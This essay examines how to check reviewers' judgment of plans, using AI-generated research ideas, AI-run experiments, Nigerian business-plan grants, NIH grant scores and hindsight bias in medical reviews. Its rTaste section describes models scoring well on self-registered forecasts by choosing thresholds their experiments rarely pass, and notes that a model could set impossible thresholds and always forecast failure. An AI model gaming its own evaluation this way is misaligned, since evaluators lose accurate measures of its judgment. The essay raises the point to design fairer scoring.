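A panel also avoids some problems of waiting for results. It can judge rejected plans as easily as accepted ones, so it avoids the problem of selective labels. If its members give their verdicts before anyone carries out the plan, they also avoid outcome bias and hindsight bias. They can also decide how much weight to give competing goals, which results alone cannot determine.

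Panels are more trustworthy on some kinds of flaw than on others. Experts can usually explain why an experiment with no comparison group cannot support its conclusion, and other experts can check the explanation. They have much less evidence when they predict which of two reasonable methods will score higher. Researchers could therefore have several experts judge each plan separately, ask for a specific flaw and a reason with each verdict, and record the verdicts before any discussion. Keeping disputed plans in the results would show how much a reviewer's score depends on which experts were asked.

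## Research ideas judged before and after they were carried out

An expert panel can judge a research idea in minutes, but checking that judgment requires carrying out the idea. Two studies have done this with enough ideas to score the early judgments. Human researchers spent about 100 hours on each idea in one study, while AI models usually built and ran each experiment in minutes in the other.

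### Forty-three ideas, 100 hours each

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared human and AI ideas for new ways to word and arrange prompts for language models. Forty-nine researchers wrote one idea each, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. Every proposal included a step-by-step plan for the experiments. Reviewers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who or what had written them, and rated the AI ideas as more novel than the researchers' ideas.

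In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 43 of these ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the AI system. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and they could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

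The random assignment avoided the problem of selective labels because an idea's chance of being tested did not depend on whether the first reviewers had liked it. It was also expensive, with wages and review fees of about $2,850 per idea at the published rates, not counting computing.

### The AI ideas lose their lead

| Average overall score | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas from people | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |
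| Ideas from the AI system | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |
| Lead of the AI ideas | 0.79 | −0.56 | −1.35 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell 1.35 points more than scores for the human ideas, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). The final scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.175). They did differ significantly in a test that treated all 181 reviews as independent, but each project had four or five reviews, and reviews of the same project are not independent. The study therefore gives good evidence that the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

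Si and colleagues argue that comparing the falls gives a clearer result because it removes the differences in quality between one idea and another. That would be true if ideas with high early scores also tended to get high late scores, but they did not:

| Correlation between early and late scores | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas from people | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
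| Ideas from the AI system | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |

When two scores are almost unrelated, subtracting one from the other adds their noise together. The comparison of falls in score was significant because the difference was larger (1.35 points instead of 0.56), not because it was more precise.

### Noisy scores and a shared preference

The correlations are themselves uncertain. With 24 ideas, the 95% confidence interval for the AI ideas' overall score runs from about −0.48 to 0.32. But there is also a reason to expect them to be low, which is that the early reviewers barely agreed with one another. Individual overall scores for human ideas in Si and colleagues' 2024 study had a standard deviation of 1.90, and each idea received about 2.4 reviews. If two reviews of the same idea had no more in common than reviews of different ideas, the ideas' average scores would have a standard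 deviation of:

1.90 ÷ √2.4 = 1.2

The actual figure was 1.16. The reviewers therefore did not detectably agree about which human ideas were better, and an average of two or three of their scores could not predict much. The averages for the AI ideas varied slightly more than they would by chance (1.34 compared with 1.14).

Noise of this kind mostly cancels out in an average over 19 or 24 ideas. The AI ideas still had an early lead after averaging, so that lead probably reflects a preference that many reviewers shared, perhaps for plans that sounded exciting.

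Wen and colleagues tested their trained system on unpublished ideas from the same project. Its score of 21 out of 33 (64%) looks better than the reviewers' record, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 78%. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing method, so always predicting the more common result would also have scored above 50%.

### Other explanations for the fall

Part of the difference could be regression to the mean. If a group of ideas happens to get lucky scores, its average will tend to fall when new reviewers score it. The 24 AI ideas had started at 5.38, but the average for all 49 of the AI system's top-ranked ideas was only 4.83. The 19 human ideas had started slightly below the average for their group. If this early luck disappeared completely, it would account for:

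(5.382 − 4.83) + (4.69 − 4.596) = 0.65

The same calculation gives an upper estimate for each score:

| Score | How much more the AI ideas fell | Most that regression could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Excitement | 1.84 | 0.63 |
| Effectiveness | 1.83 | 0.79 |
| Overall | 1.35 | 0.65 |

Regression to the mean could explain at most about half of the difference in the overall score. It would explain less if the ideas came from a second set of AI ideas that one of the researchers hand-picked, because that set started at 5.32.

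The later reviewers may have been stricter, but that would have lowered both groups' scores equally, and the human ideas' scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness changed by less than 0.1. To explain the AI ideas' larger drop, the later reviewers would have had to be stricter with those ideas in particular, without knowing which they were. They were also answering a somewhat different question, since "effectiveness" now meant actual results instead of expected ones.

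Dropouts are a more serious worry, because only 43 of the 66 researchers who joined the study finished. One stopped because the assigned idea was too vague, and Si and colleagues attribute the other 22 cases to personal reasons. But people may find it easier to leave a project that is going badly. If each group started with 33 ideas, 14 human ideas and nine AI ideas were lost. If the lost AI ideas had fallen as much as the finished ones, the lost human ideas would have needed to fall by an average of 3.8 points to erase the difference in how far the two groups' scores fell. From a starting score of 4.6, that would put them below 1, the bottom of the scale. The difference in final scores is much less secure, because it would vanish if the lost human ideas had ended at about 2.6.

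Finally, the later reviewers knew whether each method had worked. Finding that out is partly the purpose of carrying out an idea, but poor results should not make the idea less novel. Yet the AI ideas lost 1.05 points for novelty, while the human ideas lost 0.01. Ideas whose effectiveness score fell also tended to lose points for novelty (correlation 0.43). The reviewers may have marked down everything about a method that failed, which would be outcome bias. Or the finished paper may have made it easier to see how much an idea resembled earlier work. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing some reviewers the finished paper without its results.

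### Flaws that the executors repaired

The researchers who carried out the ideas made about three changes to each plan, and some of these corrected flaws that a reviewer could have found in advance. One AI plan called for a set of ethical dilemmas that did not exist. Another relied on two collections of text that lacked the social and linguistic information the experiment needed. The researchers dropped all of these from the plans. A reviewer who had objected to them would have been right, but the final scores could not show this because they applied to the repaired plans.

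Other changes made a plan worse. Six AI plans, but no human ones, called for people to judge the results, and the executors used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. An early reviewer had praised one plan for its proposed study with native speakers, but the executor removed the study and a later reviewer criticised the project for having no human evaluation. For these six ideas, the two groups of reviewers were judging different plans, although leaving all six out hardly changed the overall result (the difference between the fall in AI scores and the fall in human scores became 1.38).

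Each idea also had only one executor, so nobody can tell whether a particular project scored badly because of the idea or the person. This matters less for the group averages, because reviewers gave the code for human and AI ideas the same average rating and found the projects about equally faithful to the original plans. But the executors spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas.

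### 415 small experiments

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, used AI models for every step, which reduced the cost of proposing, building and running an experiment to between $3 and $5. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five follow-up experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of copies. One of the 84 attempts produced nothing, which left 415 experiments. The procedure had six steps:

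1. The model reads the paper and its code, searches for earlier work, and commits to five experiments. For each, it states a hypothesis and a "registered event", meaning that a measured number will pass a threshold the model has chosen.
2. It gives the probability that each event will occur and ranks the five experiments by how much they are worth pursuing. It knows that all five will run.
3. A fresh copy of the same model makes the same forecasts and ranking from the paper and the five plans alone. So do the other five models.
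4. An executor, either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, writes the code and runs the experiment. It has one graphics processor (GPU) for at most 45 minutes and does not see the forecasts or the ranking.
5. The evaluation program deletes the executor's results and runs its code again on a new machine. This second run determines whether the event occurred.
6. Three auditor models judge whether the experiment followed its plan and produced valid evidence. If most of them answer yes to both questions, it counts as sound. They also rate its research value.

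The executors attempted every experiment, including those the models had ranked last, and all but three produced a result. The models' low rankings could therefore be checked against results as well as their high ones.

### Forecasts and easy targets

Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, for which lower is better:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

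The models that proposed the experiments scored 0.192 on forecasting the results, where lower is better. A simple forecast that gave every experiment the average success rate on the other six papers scored 0.240, so the models could predict their own experiments' results to some extent. But their advantage over a fresh copy that had read only the paper and the plans was just 0.006 (95% confidence interval −0.009 to 0.021), so their extra reading and searching made no measurable difference. This may be partly because every plan had to be detailed enough for a separate executor, which left little information that only the proposer had. The average of all six models' outside forecasts scored 0.179, better than the proposers.

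The scores of individual models are harder to compare because each model set its own thresholds. If an event occurs in a share *p* of a model's experiments, always forecasting *p* gives a Brier score of *p* × (1 − *p*). We calculated the last two columns from the published rates:

| Model | Events that occurred | Brier score | Constant forecast | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 | 25% |
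| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 | 20% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 | −22% |

GPT-6 Astra scored much better than Claude Opus 5.5, mostly because it chose thresholds that its experiments rarely passed. The two models are fairly close when each is compared with the constant forecast. A model could get an excellent Brier score by setting thresholds that nothing could pass and forecasting failure every time. If researchers score a reviewer by its registered forecasts, someone else should therefore set the thresholds.

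### First choices and first drafts

Each model's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick from five. The simpler rule of always choosing the experiment the model wrote first would have worked about as well, matching the auditors three percentage points less often (95% confidence interval for the difference −8 to 15). The models ranked their first-written experiment at the top 47% of the time. The top choice of a fresh copy of the model also matched the auditors' about as often as the top choice of the copy that had proposed the experiments.

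The models may agree with the auditors partly because the auditors had seen the results. The registered event occurred in 47% of the experiments that the models ranked first and 29% of those they ranked last. The auditors also ranked sound experiments higher when the event had occurred, although they were instructed not to. Kanke explains that these experiments mostly gave clearer evidence. Still, a model that favours experiments whose event is likely to occur will tend to agree with such auditors even if it cannot recognise an important question. Researchers could check for this by having another group rank the experiments before they are carried out.

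### A missed threshold

For one paper, four of the 83 sets included an experiment testing whether a language model's own errors damage its output more than random errors of the same size. All three models that later reviewed the evidence rated all four experiments as supporting the hypothesis. The events occurred for the three experiments whose threshold was a difference of five percentage points, but the event did not occur for the fourth, whose threshold was eight points.

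The type of threshold matters as well as its height. Suppose an experiment finds a difference of six points, with a 95% confidence interval from two to ten. It passes a five-point threshold if the threshold applies to the measured difference, but fails if it applies to the lower end of the interval. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually used the stricter test. Among sound experiments, the event occurred in 28 of the 125 that used the end of a confidence interval and in 96 of the 213 that used a plain threshold.

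An experiment can therefore miss its threshold and still answer its question. Of the 234 sound experiments that missed their threshold, the reviewing models judged the evidence informative in half, mostly because it counted against the hypothesis. They also judged the evidence inconclusive in 20% of the sound experiments that met their threshold. Scoring reviewers by whether experiments met their thresholds would penalize them for approving the roughly 117 that missed but were judged informative.

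This would matter less for a commercial or medical plan, because the people who propose it usually want the result and not just the information. But they still have to choose a threshold for success. A reviewer may have been right to approve a hospital's plan to reduce waiting times by ten minutes, even if it reduces them by only seven and so misses its target.

### Executors and auditors

The auditors judged 18% of the experiments carried out by Claude Opus 5.5 to be unsound, compared with 3% of those carried out by GPT-6.1 Sol. The two models ran different experiments, but Kanke alternated the models across the papers, so differences between the plans probably do not explain the sixfold gap. A good plan was therefore more likely to receive a bad mark if it was assigned to Opus.

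The auditors may also have contributed to the gap, because they agreed poorly about whether an experiment had followed its plan. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.09 to 0.32 across the three pairs of auditors. They agreed better about whether the evidence was valid (0.44 to 0.66). Both executors also served as auditors, and their experiments produced informative evidence equally often.

Kanke tested the auditors by having another model plant one defect in each of ten finished experiments. By majority vote, the three auditors flagged eight of the altered copies and none of the originals. With the usual correction for small samples, this gives a high d′ of about 2.4, but the test covered only ten experiments from one paper.

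One way to make comparisons fairer is to give every proposer the same executor. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, did this in a study of how well people and AI models design experiments. Each proposer worked on a fixed problem, such as choosing training data, and described experiments for Claude Opus 4.8 to carry out. The proposer saw each result before designing the next experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing time different proposers needed to reach the same score:

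compute multiplier = time the best human expert needed ÷ time the model needed

If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn warn that a different executor could change these multipliers. A fixed executor is equally available to everyone, but it may carry out some proposers' plans better than others'.

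### Which plans can be run cheaply

The experiments in Kanke's study were cheap because they used public data and small AI models, needed no human participants and produced a number within 45 minutes. A failed experiment harmed nobody, and the next could start from the same point. Some software changes and some analyses of existing data also meet these conditions. The experiments were meant to show whether larger studies would be worthwhile, but nobody ran those studies, and a reviewer who correctly predicts an experiment's result might still be wrong about the larger study.

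When runs are inexpensive, it is also tempting to try many plans and report the best. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared AI and human ideas for reducing faults such as deception in small language models. They carried out 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven types of fault, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. This result is more relevant to current models than the fall in scores found by Si and colleagues, whose AI system used a model from 2024. But the AI agents, unlike the human researchers, could revise their methods after seeing the results.

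The AI agents' score was also the highest of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Running the winning method again and reporting only the new score would remove it.

When each run costs thousands of dollars, researchers can carry out a random sample of the plans. Suppose reviewers approve 20 of 100 plans. Researchers could run all 20, plus ten chosen at random from the 80 rejected plans, and count each of those ten as eight plans. If two of the ten succeed, about 16 of the rejected plans would probably have succeeded. Researchers could not make this estimate without the sample, but it is rough, because one more success in the sample would raise it to 24.

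Researchers cannot use this method for plans that are dangerous, irreversible or tied to one place and time. A hospital can move its patient records only once, and nobody would carry out a rejected move to score the people who rejected it. But researchers can often test part of such a plan. Before the veterans' hospital launched its new system, staff could have sent trial orders, including some with mistakes, through a copy of the software and checked whether each one arrived. This test might have revealed the hidden queue before any patient's order went missing, but it would not have shown whether doctors could keep up with their appointments once the system was in use.

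## Business plans and grant proposals followed after the funding decision

When a government or a research funder pays for a plan, the applicant carries it out, and researchers can wait and measure the result. This costs them far less than paying to have every plan run. But funders rarely support plans that their reviewers rejected, so researchers usually have results only for approved plans. A business plan competition in Nigeria is a partial exception, because it drew many of its winners by lot. The consequences that matter may also take decades to appear, so researchers rely on proxies such as a firm's size after three years or how often other scientists cite a paper.

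### How YouWiN! chose its winners

The Nigerian government launched YouWiN! in 2011 for people aged 40 or younger who wanted to start or expand a business. *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (McKenzie, 2017) describes its first year. The organisers received 23,844 short applications and invited 6,000 of the applicants to a four-day training course. Of those who attended, 4,510 submitted a full business plan.

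McKenzie and Sansone report in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* that these plans averaged 13,000 words, plus spreadsheets. Twenty judges with experience of Nigerian business spent 30 to 45 minutes on each plan, without seeing the applicant's name. They scored it on ten criteria, including the owner's management skills, the market, the number of jobs it was likely to create and an overall impression of its chances. A second team re-scored 204 of the plans, and its average was within 0.4 points of the judges' average on a 100-point scale. The two teams were therefore about equally strict, but they could still have preferred different plans.

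The organisers picked 2,400 semifinalists and awarded 480 grants to the top-scoring plans nationally and in each region. They then dropped plans that had scored below 30 and drew most of the other winners by lot from the remaining 1,841. After disqualifications and replacements, the lottery had 729 winners and 1,112 non-winners. Competition winners received about $49,000 on average, in four instalments.

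Chance decided which lottery entrants got the money, so winners and non-winners were alike on average before the grants. Researchers surveyed both groups one, two, three and five years after they applied. In the third year, they reached 87% of winners and 80.5% of non-winners.

### What the judges' scores predicted

McKenzie and Sansone compared the scores with the applicants' results after three years. They included the top-scoring winners and 199 applicants whose plans had not reached the semifinal. They analysed winners and non-winners separately because the money changed the results.

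Scores ranged from 2 to 91, and firm size also varied widely. Among winners still in business, a firm at the 90th percentile of employment had 20 employees, five times as many as one at the 10th. Among non-winners, however, scores had no significant relationship with survival, employment, sales or profit. Among winners, firms with higher scores employed more people, but the model explained only about 2% of the variation in employment, and the relationship was no longer significant once McKenzie and Sansone controlled for the larger grants that high-scoring firms had received.

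One of the ten criteria, the owner's ability to manage, did better. Marks for it predicted all four results among non-winners, even after a correction for multiple tests, but none among winners.

McKenzie and Sansone also tried to predict the results without the judges. They fitted each model to 80% of the firms and tested it on the other 20%. The simple models used a few characteristics that economists thought would matter, such as age, gender, business sector and performance on the Raven test, a set of puzzles that measures abstract reasoning. The machine learning models could choose from 566 pieces of information.

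| Basis for the prediction | Correct about whether a non-winner was running a business |
|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 58.8% |
| Judges' scores | No better than always answering "yes" |
| Raven test alone | 67.1% |
| Two simple models | 63.9% and 67.1% |
| Three machine learning models | 60.2% to 66.2% |

No method predicted the size of a business well. The best model explained about 15% of the variation in employment among winners. No method explained more than 13% of the variation in profit among non-winners, or as much as 4% among winners.

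An investor might care only about finding the few firms that grow fastest. The tenth of plans that judges scored highest included 13% to 16% of the firms that were later in the top tenth for employment or profit. Choosing plans at random would have included about 10%, and the top tenth chosen by the other methods typically included about 20%. But each test group had only about 21 top firms, so the judges found about three of them and the other methods about four.

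The comparison also favours the models because they were fitted to the results of other firms in the same competition, which the judges did not have. Interviewers gave the Raven test only after the competition, so the organisers could not have used it to choose winners. McKenzie and Sansone assume that applicants would have scored much the same when they applied.

The judges might have done better with a wider range of applicants, since the first round had already removed three-quarters of them. But if judges are good mainly at recognising hopeless plans, the lowest-scoring plans should still have done worse than the rest. McKenzie and Sansone found no sign of this among the non-winners.

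### Plans without the money to carry them out

These results are weaker evidence about how well judges find flaws than they seem, because each business plan explained how the applicant would spend the grant, and the non-winners never received it. If a judge approved a plan to build a catfish farm with $50,000, the applicant's failure to build one without the money does not show that the judge was wrong.

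The winners provide a fairer test because they had the money. But 93.6% of them were still running a business after three years, which left very few failures to predict. The judges' scores did not predict differences in profit either, though profit depends on much besides the plan.

### Doing well and gaining from the money

The organisers asked the judges to find the firms most likely to succeed. A government that wants to create jobs needs to know something else, which is how much difference the money would make:

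gain from the grant = result with the grant − result without it

Nobody can observe both results for the same firm, but the lottery makes it possible to estimate a group's average gain. McKenzie did this separately for applicants who already had a business and those who planned to start one. The table shows the estimates after three years.

| | Existing businesses | New businesses |
|---|---|---|
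| Running a business without the grant | 75.9% | 54.0% |
| Increase from winning | 19.5 percentage points | 37.3 percentage points |
| Average workers without the grant | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Increase from winning | 4.4 | 5.2 |

Without help, owners of existing businesses were more likely to be running a business later than people who planned a new one, but winning raised that chance almost twice as much for the people with new plans. The two groups also differed in how many workers they gained from winning, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The organisers had deliberately favoured existing businesses throughout the competition. A reviewer with the same preference would score well if researchers measured how many of her choices survived, but badly if they measured how much winning improved the chance of survival.

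McKenzie and Sansone report that the judges' scores had no significant relationship with how much applicants had gained after three years. After one year, people with high-scoring plans for new businesses had, if anything, gained less than those with low-scoring ones.

### Grant scores and citations

Research funders seldom choose by lottery, so they usually have results only for the proposals they rated highly. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, asks committees of scientists to score proposals. It converts the scores to percentiles and mostly funds proposals in order, starting with the lowest percentile, which is the best.

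One analysis of more than 130,000 grants the NIH funded from 1980 to 2008 found that better scores were followed by more publications and citations. It compared grants reviewed by the same committee in the same year and adjusted for each applicant's earlier record. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with about 15% fewer citations.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, arguing that the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

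They also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen grant with above-median citations had received a better score than a randomly chosen grant with below-median citations. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The scores had an AUC of 0.54, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.14 if the scores follow normal curves.

The two findings are compatible because researchers with data on more than 100,000 grants can detect a small average difference that is almost useless for choosing between two particular proposals. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell sound proposals from seriously flawed ones, but they object to using the scores to rank good proposals. They suggest that the NIH could identify the best 20% and choose among them by lottery.

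### How a narrow range weakens a correlation

Reviewers may also predict results better across all proposals than among the funded ones. In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Lindner and Nakamura (2015) looked at 39,337 proposals from 2007 and 2008. The NIH funded 17.4% of them, and 97% of the funded proposals had scores of 30 or better. A study of funded grants therefore mostly compares good proposals with each other and leaves out the weak ones that reviewers may have been right to reject.

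Lindner and Nakamura give an example from pilot selection. Scores on an entry test had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training across all candidates, but only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores. These top candidates had similar scores, so the differences in their training results came mostly from things the test did not measure.

A standard formula shows the size of the effect, provided that results rise steadily with scores and vary equally at every score:

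correlation among funded proposals = *r* × *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

Here *r* is the correlation among all proposals, and *u* is the standard deviation of the funded proposals' scores divided by that of all the scores. If *r* is 0.4 and *u* is 0.25, the correlation among funded proposals is:

0.4 × 0.25 ÷ √(1 − 0.16 + 0.01) = 0.11

Scores that explain 16% of the variation among all proposals would then explain only about 1% among the funded ones. The 1% that Fang and colleagues found therefore does not rule out that NIH reviewers have this much skill. It does not prove it either, because nobody knows what the rejected proposals would have produced.

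A few proposals with poor scores get funded, but they are not typical of that group. NIH officials choose the ones they consider promising and negotiate changes with the applicants, who may correct a weak design or drop an unnecessary experiment. The original score stays on record, so if the revised project succeeds, the reviewers who found the flaw appear to have been wrong.

Lindner and Nakamura conclude that a fair test would require funding proposals at random across the whole range of scores. They work at the NIH centre that manages most of these reviews, so they have an interest in defending the system, but that doesn't affect whether their statistical argument is valid.

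### What proxies reward

Researchers also use citations to test AI models because citations are easy to count. *TastyBench* ranks 38 papers on training language models by citation velocity, the number of citations they gained per month over their first 15 months. It had AI models choose between two papers at a time from short summaries. The 2025 models did badly. *TastyBench* concludes that they did not have superhuman research judgment, but it has no human scores for comparison. The models may have done badly because they lacked judgment or because the summaries didn't contain enough information for anyone to predict the citations.

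Citation velocity favours papers that other researchers can use immediately. Suppose one paper receives ten citations a month for 15 months and is then forgotten. Another receives two a month over the same period, but ten years later everyone in the field relies on it. The first paper has five times the velocity, and a reviewer who preferred the second would be marked wrong.

Early results can also mislead researchers about businesses. Among YouWiN! applicants planning a new business, winning added an average of 1.4 workers after one year, 6.0 after two, 5.2 after three and 2.6 after five, when Nigeria was in a recession. The first survey took place about six months after the first payment, before most winners had received all their money. A reviewer who predicted that the grants would create few jobs would have seemed more accurate after one year than after two.

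People can also influence a proxy when they know someone is measuring it. YouWiN! winners had to reach targets for sales and staff to receive their last two instalments. McKenzie found that most winners reported more employees to the programme than to the independent survey. He trusted the survey more, partly because interviewers who visited the businesses had counted the workers they could see. A reviewer scored against the programme's records would have received credit for jobs that may not have existed.

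Citations partly measure what is fashionable. According to Lindner and Nakamura, scientists tend to cite papers that help them persuade readers, and they cite striking positive results more often than equally relevant weak ones. Even the results of papers with more than 1,000 citations often fail to replicate. If a reviewer rejects a proposal because the experiment is too small to give a reliable answer, and the experiment then produces an exciting false result that is widely cited, a score based on citations will mark her wrong even though she found a real flaw.

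### Running some of the rejected plans

A better proxy would not solve the problem of selective labels, because rejected plans would still have no results. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017), which introduced the term, gives the example of bail, where researchers learn whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases him.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes advising a company that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. Repayment records existed only for loans the officers had approved, so the company could check the system's decisions to refuse those loans, but not its decisions to approve loans the officers had refused. Similarly, researchers who test a new plan reviewer on old cases can check her objections to funded plans, but not her approvals of rejected ones.

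Suppose a panel reads 100 plans, approves 70 and rejects 30. Of the approved plans, 14 fail and 56 succeed. To calculate the panel's hit rate and false alarm rate, with failure as the reference standard, researchers need to know how many of the 30 rejected plans would have failed. Without further evidence, that number could be anywhere from 0 to 30.

Researchers therefore choose ten of the 30 at random and have them carried out. Six of the ten fail, which suggests that 18 of all 30 would have failed and 12 would have succeeded:

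hit rate = 18 ÷ (18 + 14) = 18 ÷ 32 = 56%

false alarm rate = 12 ÷ (12 + 56) = 12 ÷ 68 = 18%

With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the number of failures among the 30 rejected plans is wide, from 10 to 25.

| Rejected plans that would have failed | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest possible without any runs) | 0% | 35% |
| 10 (low end of the interval) | 42% | 26% |
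| 18 (estimate) | 56% | 18% |
| 25 (high end of the interval) | 64% | 8% |
| 30 (highest possible without any runs) | 68% | 0% |

The panel's d′ is estimated at about 1.1, but it could be as low as 0.4 or as high as 1.8. The panel is probably better than chance, but the runs so far are not enough to tell whether it is mediocre or good. If researchers ran 20 of the rejected plans and 12 failed, the estimate would still be 18, but the interval would narrow to between 14 and 21, which would put the hit rate between 50% and 60%.

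The method works only if chance decides which rejected plans go ahead. If officials choose the most promising ones, as they do at the NIH, too few will fail and the panel will look worse than it is. The people carrying out the plans should also not know which ones the panel rejected, since they might put less effort into those. YouWiN!'s organisers partly met this condition by not announcing that they had drawn some winners by lot. But their lottery included only semifinalists, so it provides no evidence about how the 2,110 plans that did not reach the semifinal would have done with a grant.

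### Plans too dangerous to draw by lot

Researchers have to leave potentially deadly plans out of the draw, so the sample can't show how many of those plans would have failed. Suppose the panel rejected 30 plans, five of them because they were too dangerous to try. Researchers draw ten of the other 25, and six fail, so they estimate that 15 of the 25 would have failed. The panel's hit rate could be anywhere from 52% (15 ÷ 29), if none of the five dangerous plans would have failed, to 59% (20 ÷ 34), if all five would have.

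That range looks small because every failure counts equally. If the failure of a dangerous plan counts ten times as much as an ordinary failure, the highest possible hit rate rises to 82% (65 ÷ 79), while the lowest stays at 52%. Running all 25 other plans would not narrow this gap, because the panel's record would be the same whether it was right about all five dangers or had imagined them.

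## Medical decisions judged by reviewers who know how they ended

Researchers can ask experts to review a finished case and decide whether the people involved made a mistake, instead of relying on a proxy such as a firm's number of workers or a paper's citations. Hospitals do this after a patient comes to harm. The experts can allow for circumstances that a proxy leaves out, such as an emergency or an unusual patient. But they usually know how the case ended, and this affects their opinion of the earlier decisions.

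### The same care with a worse injury

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, measured how knowing the outcome affected anaesthetists' judgments of care. They started with 21 real cases in which patients had been injured under anaesthesia, some temporarily and others permanently. They then wrote a second version of each case that differed only in its outcome, replacing a temporary injury with a plausible permanent one, or the reverse.

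The researchers randomly divided the original and altered cases into two sets and assigned them to 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study. Each anaesthetist rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, based on their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice.

In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers were significantly less likely to approve of the care when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (2011), a summary on a US government patient-safety website, describes the effect as a roughly 30% higher chance of a "substandard" verdict. That isn't quite the same, because some of the lost "appropriate" ratings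 may have become "impossible to judge".

The experiment does not show which ratings were right, because every patient suffered some injury and no group of reviewers read the cases without being told the outcome. The reviewers may have been too harsh when the injury was permanent, too lenient when it was temporary, or both.

The effect also varies from case to case. St Emlyn's' *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, a blog post for emergency doctors, quotes a study by Banham-Hall and Stevens in which clinicians reviewed case notes. They scored the care of a patient with a headache as poor if the patient died and adequate if the patient recovered fully (p = 0.0003). Senior clinicians were just as susceptible as junior ones. But in a case of chest pain, the outcome made no difference to the scores. Outcomes may influence reviewers less when the rules for treating a condition are clear, though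 the study did not test this.

### Outcome bias: judging a gamble by whether it paid off

Someone who learns that a patient died may conclude that the operation was riskier than it had seemed. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told people the exact risk. Twenty students read about a 55-year-old man whose heart condition caused chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated the thinking behind this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

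The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in their ending, the average gap was 0.70 points. The students knew the odds in both versions, so the death gave them no reason to change their estimate of the risk, but they still thought worse of the same decision.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the ending should have affected their ratings. Seven said no, but those seven still gave higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

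People also judge a decision by how the rejected option would have turned out. In another of the experiments, a man took a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 15.1 if they read that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if they read that it would have won. The same bias could lower the score of a reviewer who rejects a hospital's plan if a neighbouring hospital then tries something similar and it works.

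### Hindsight bias: thinking the result was predictable

Hindsight bias changes the probabilities people assign to outcomes. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that established this. Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group was not told how the event had ended. Each of the other four groups read a different ending, presented as the true one, so three groups received a false ending.

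Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%, the largest shift in the study. Across 24 comparisons, reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points, whether or not the report was true.

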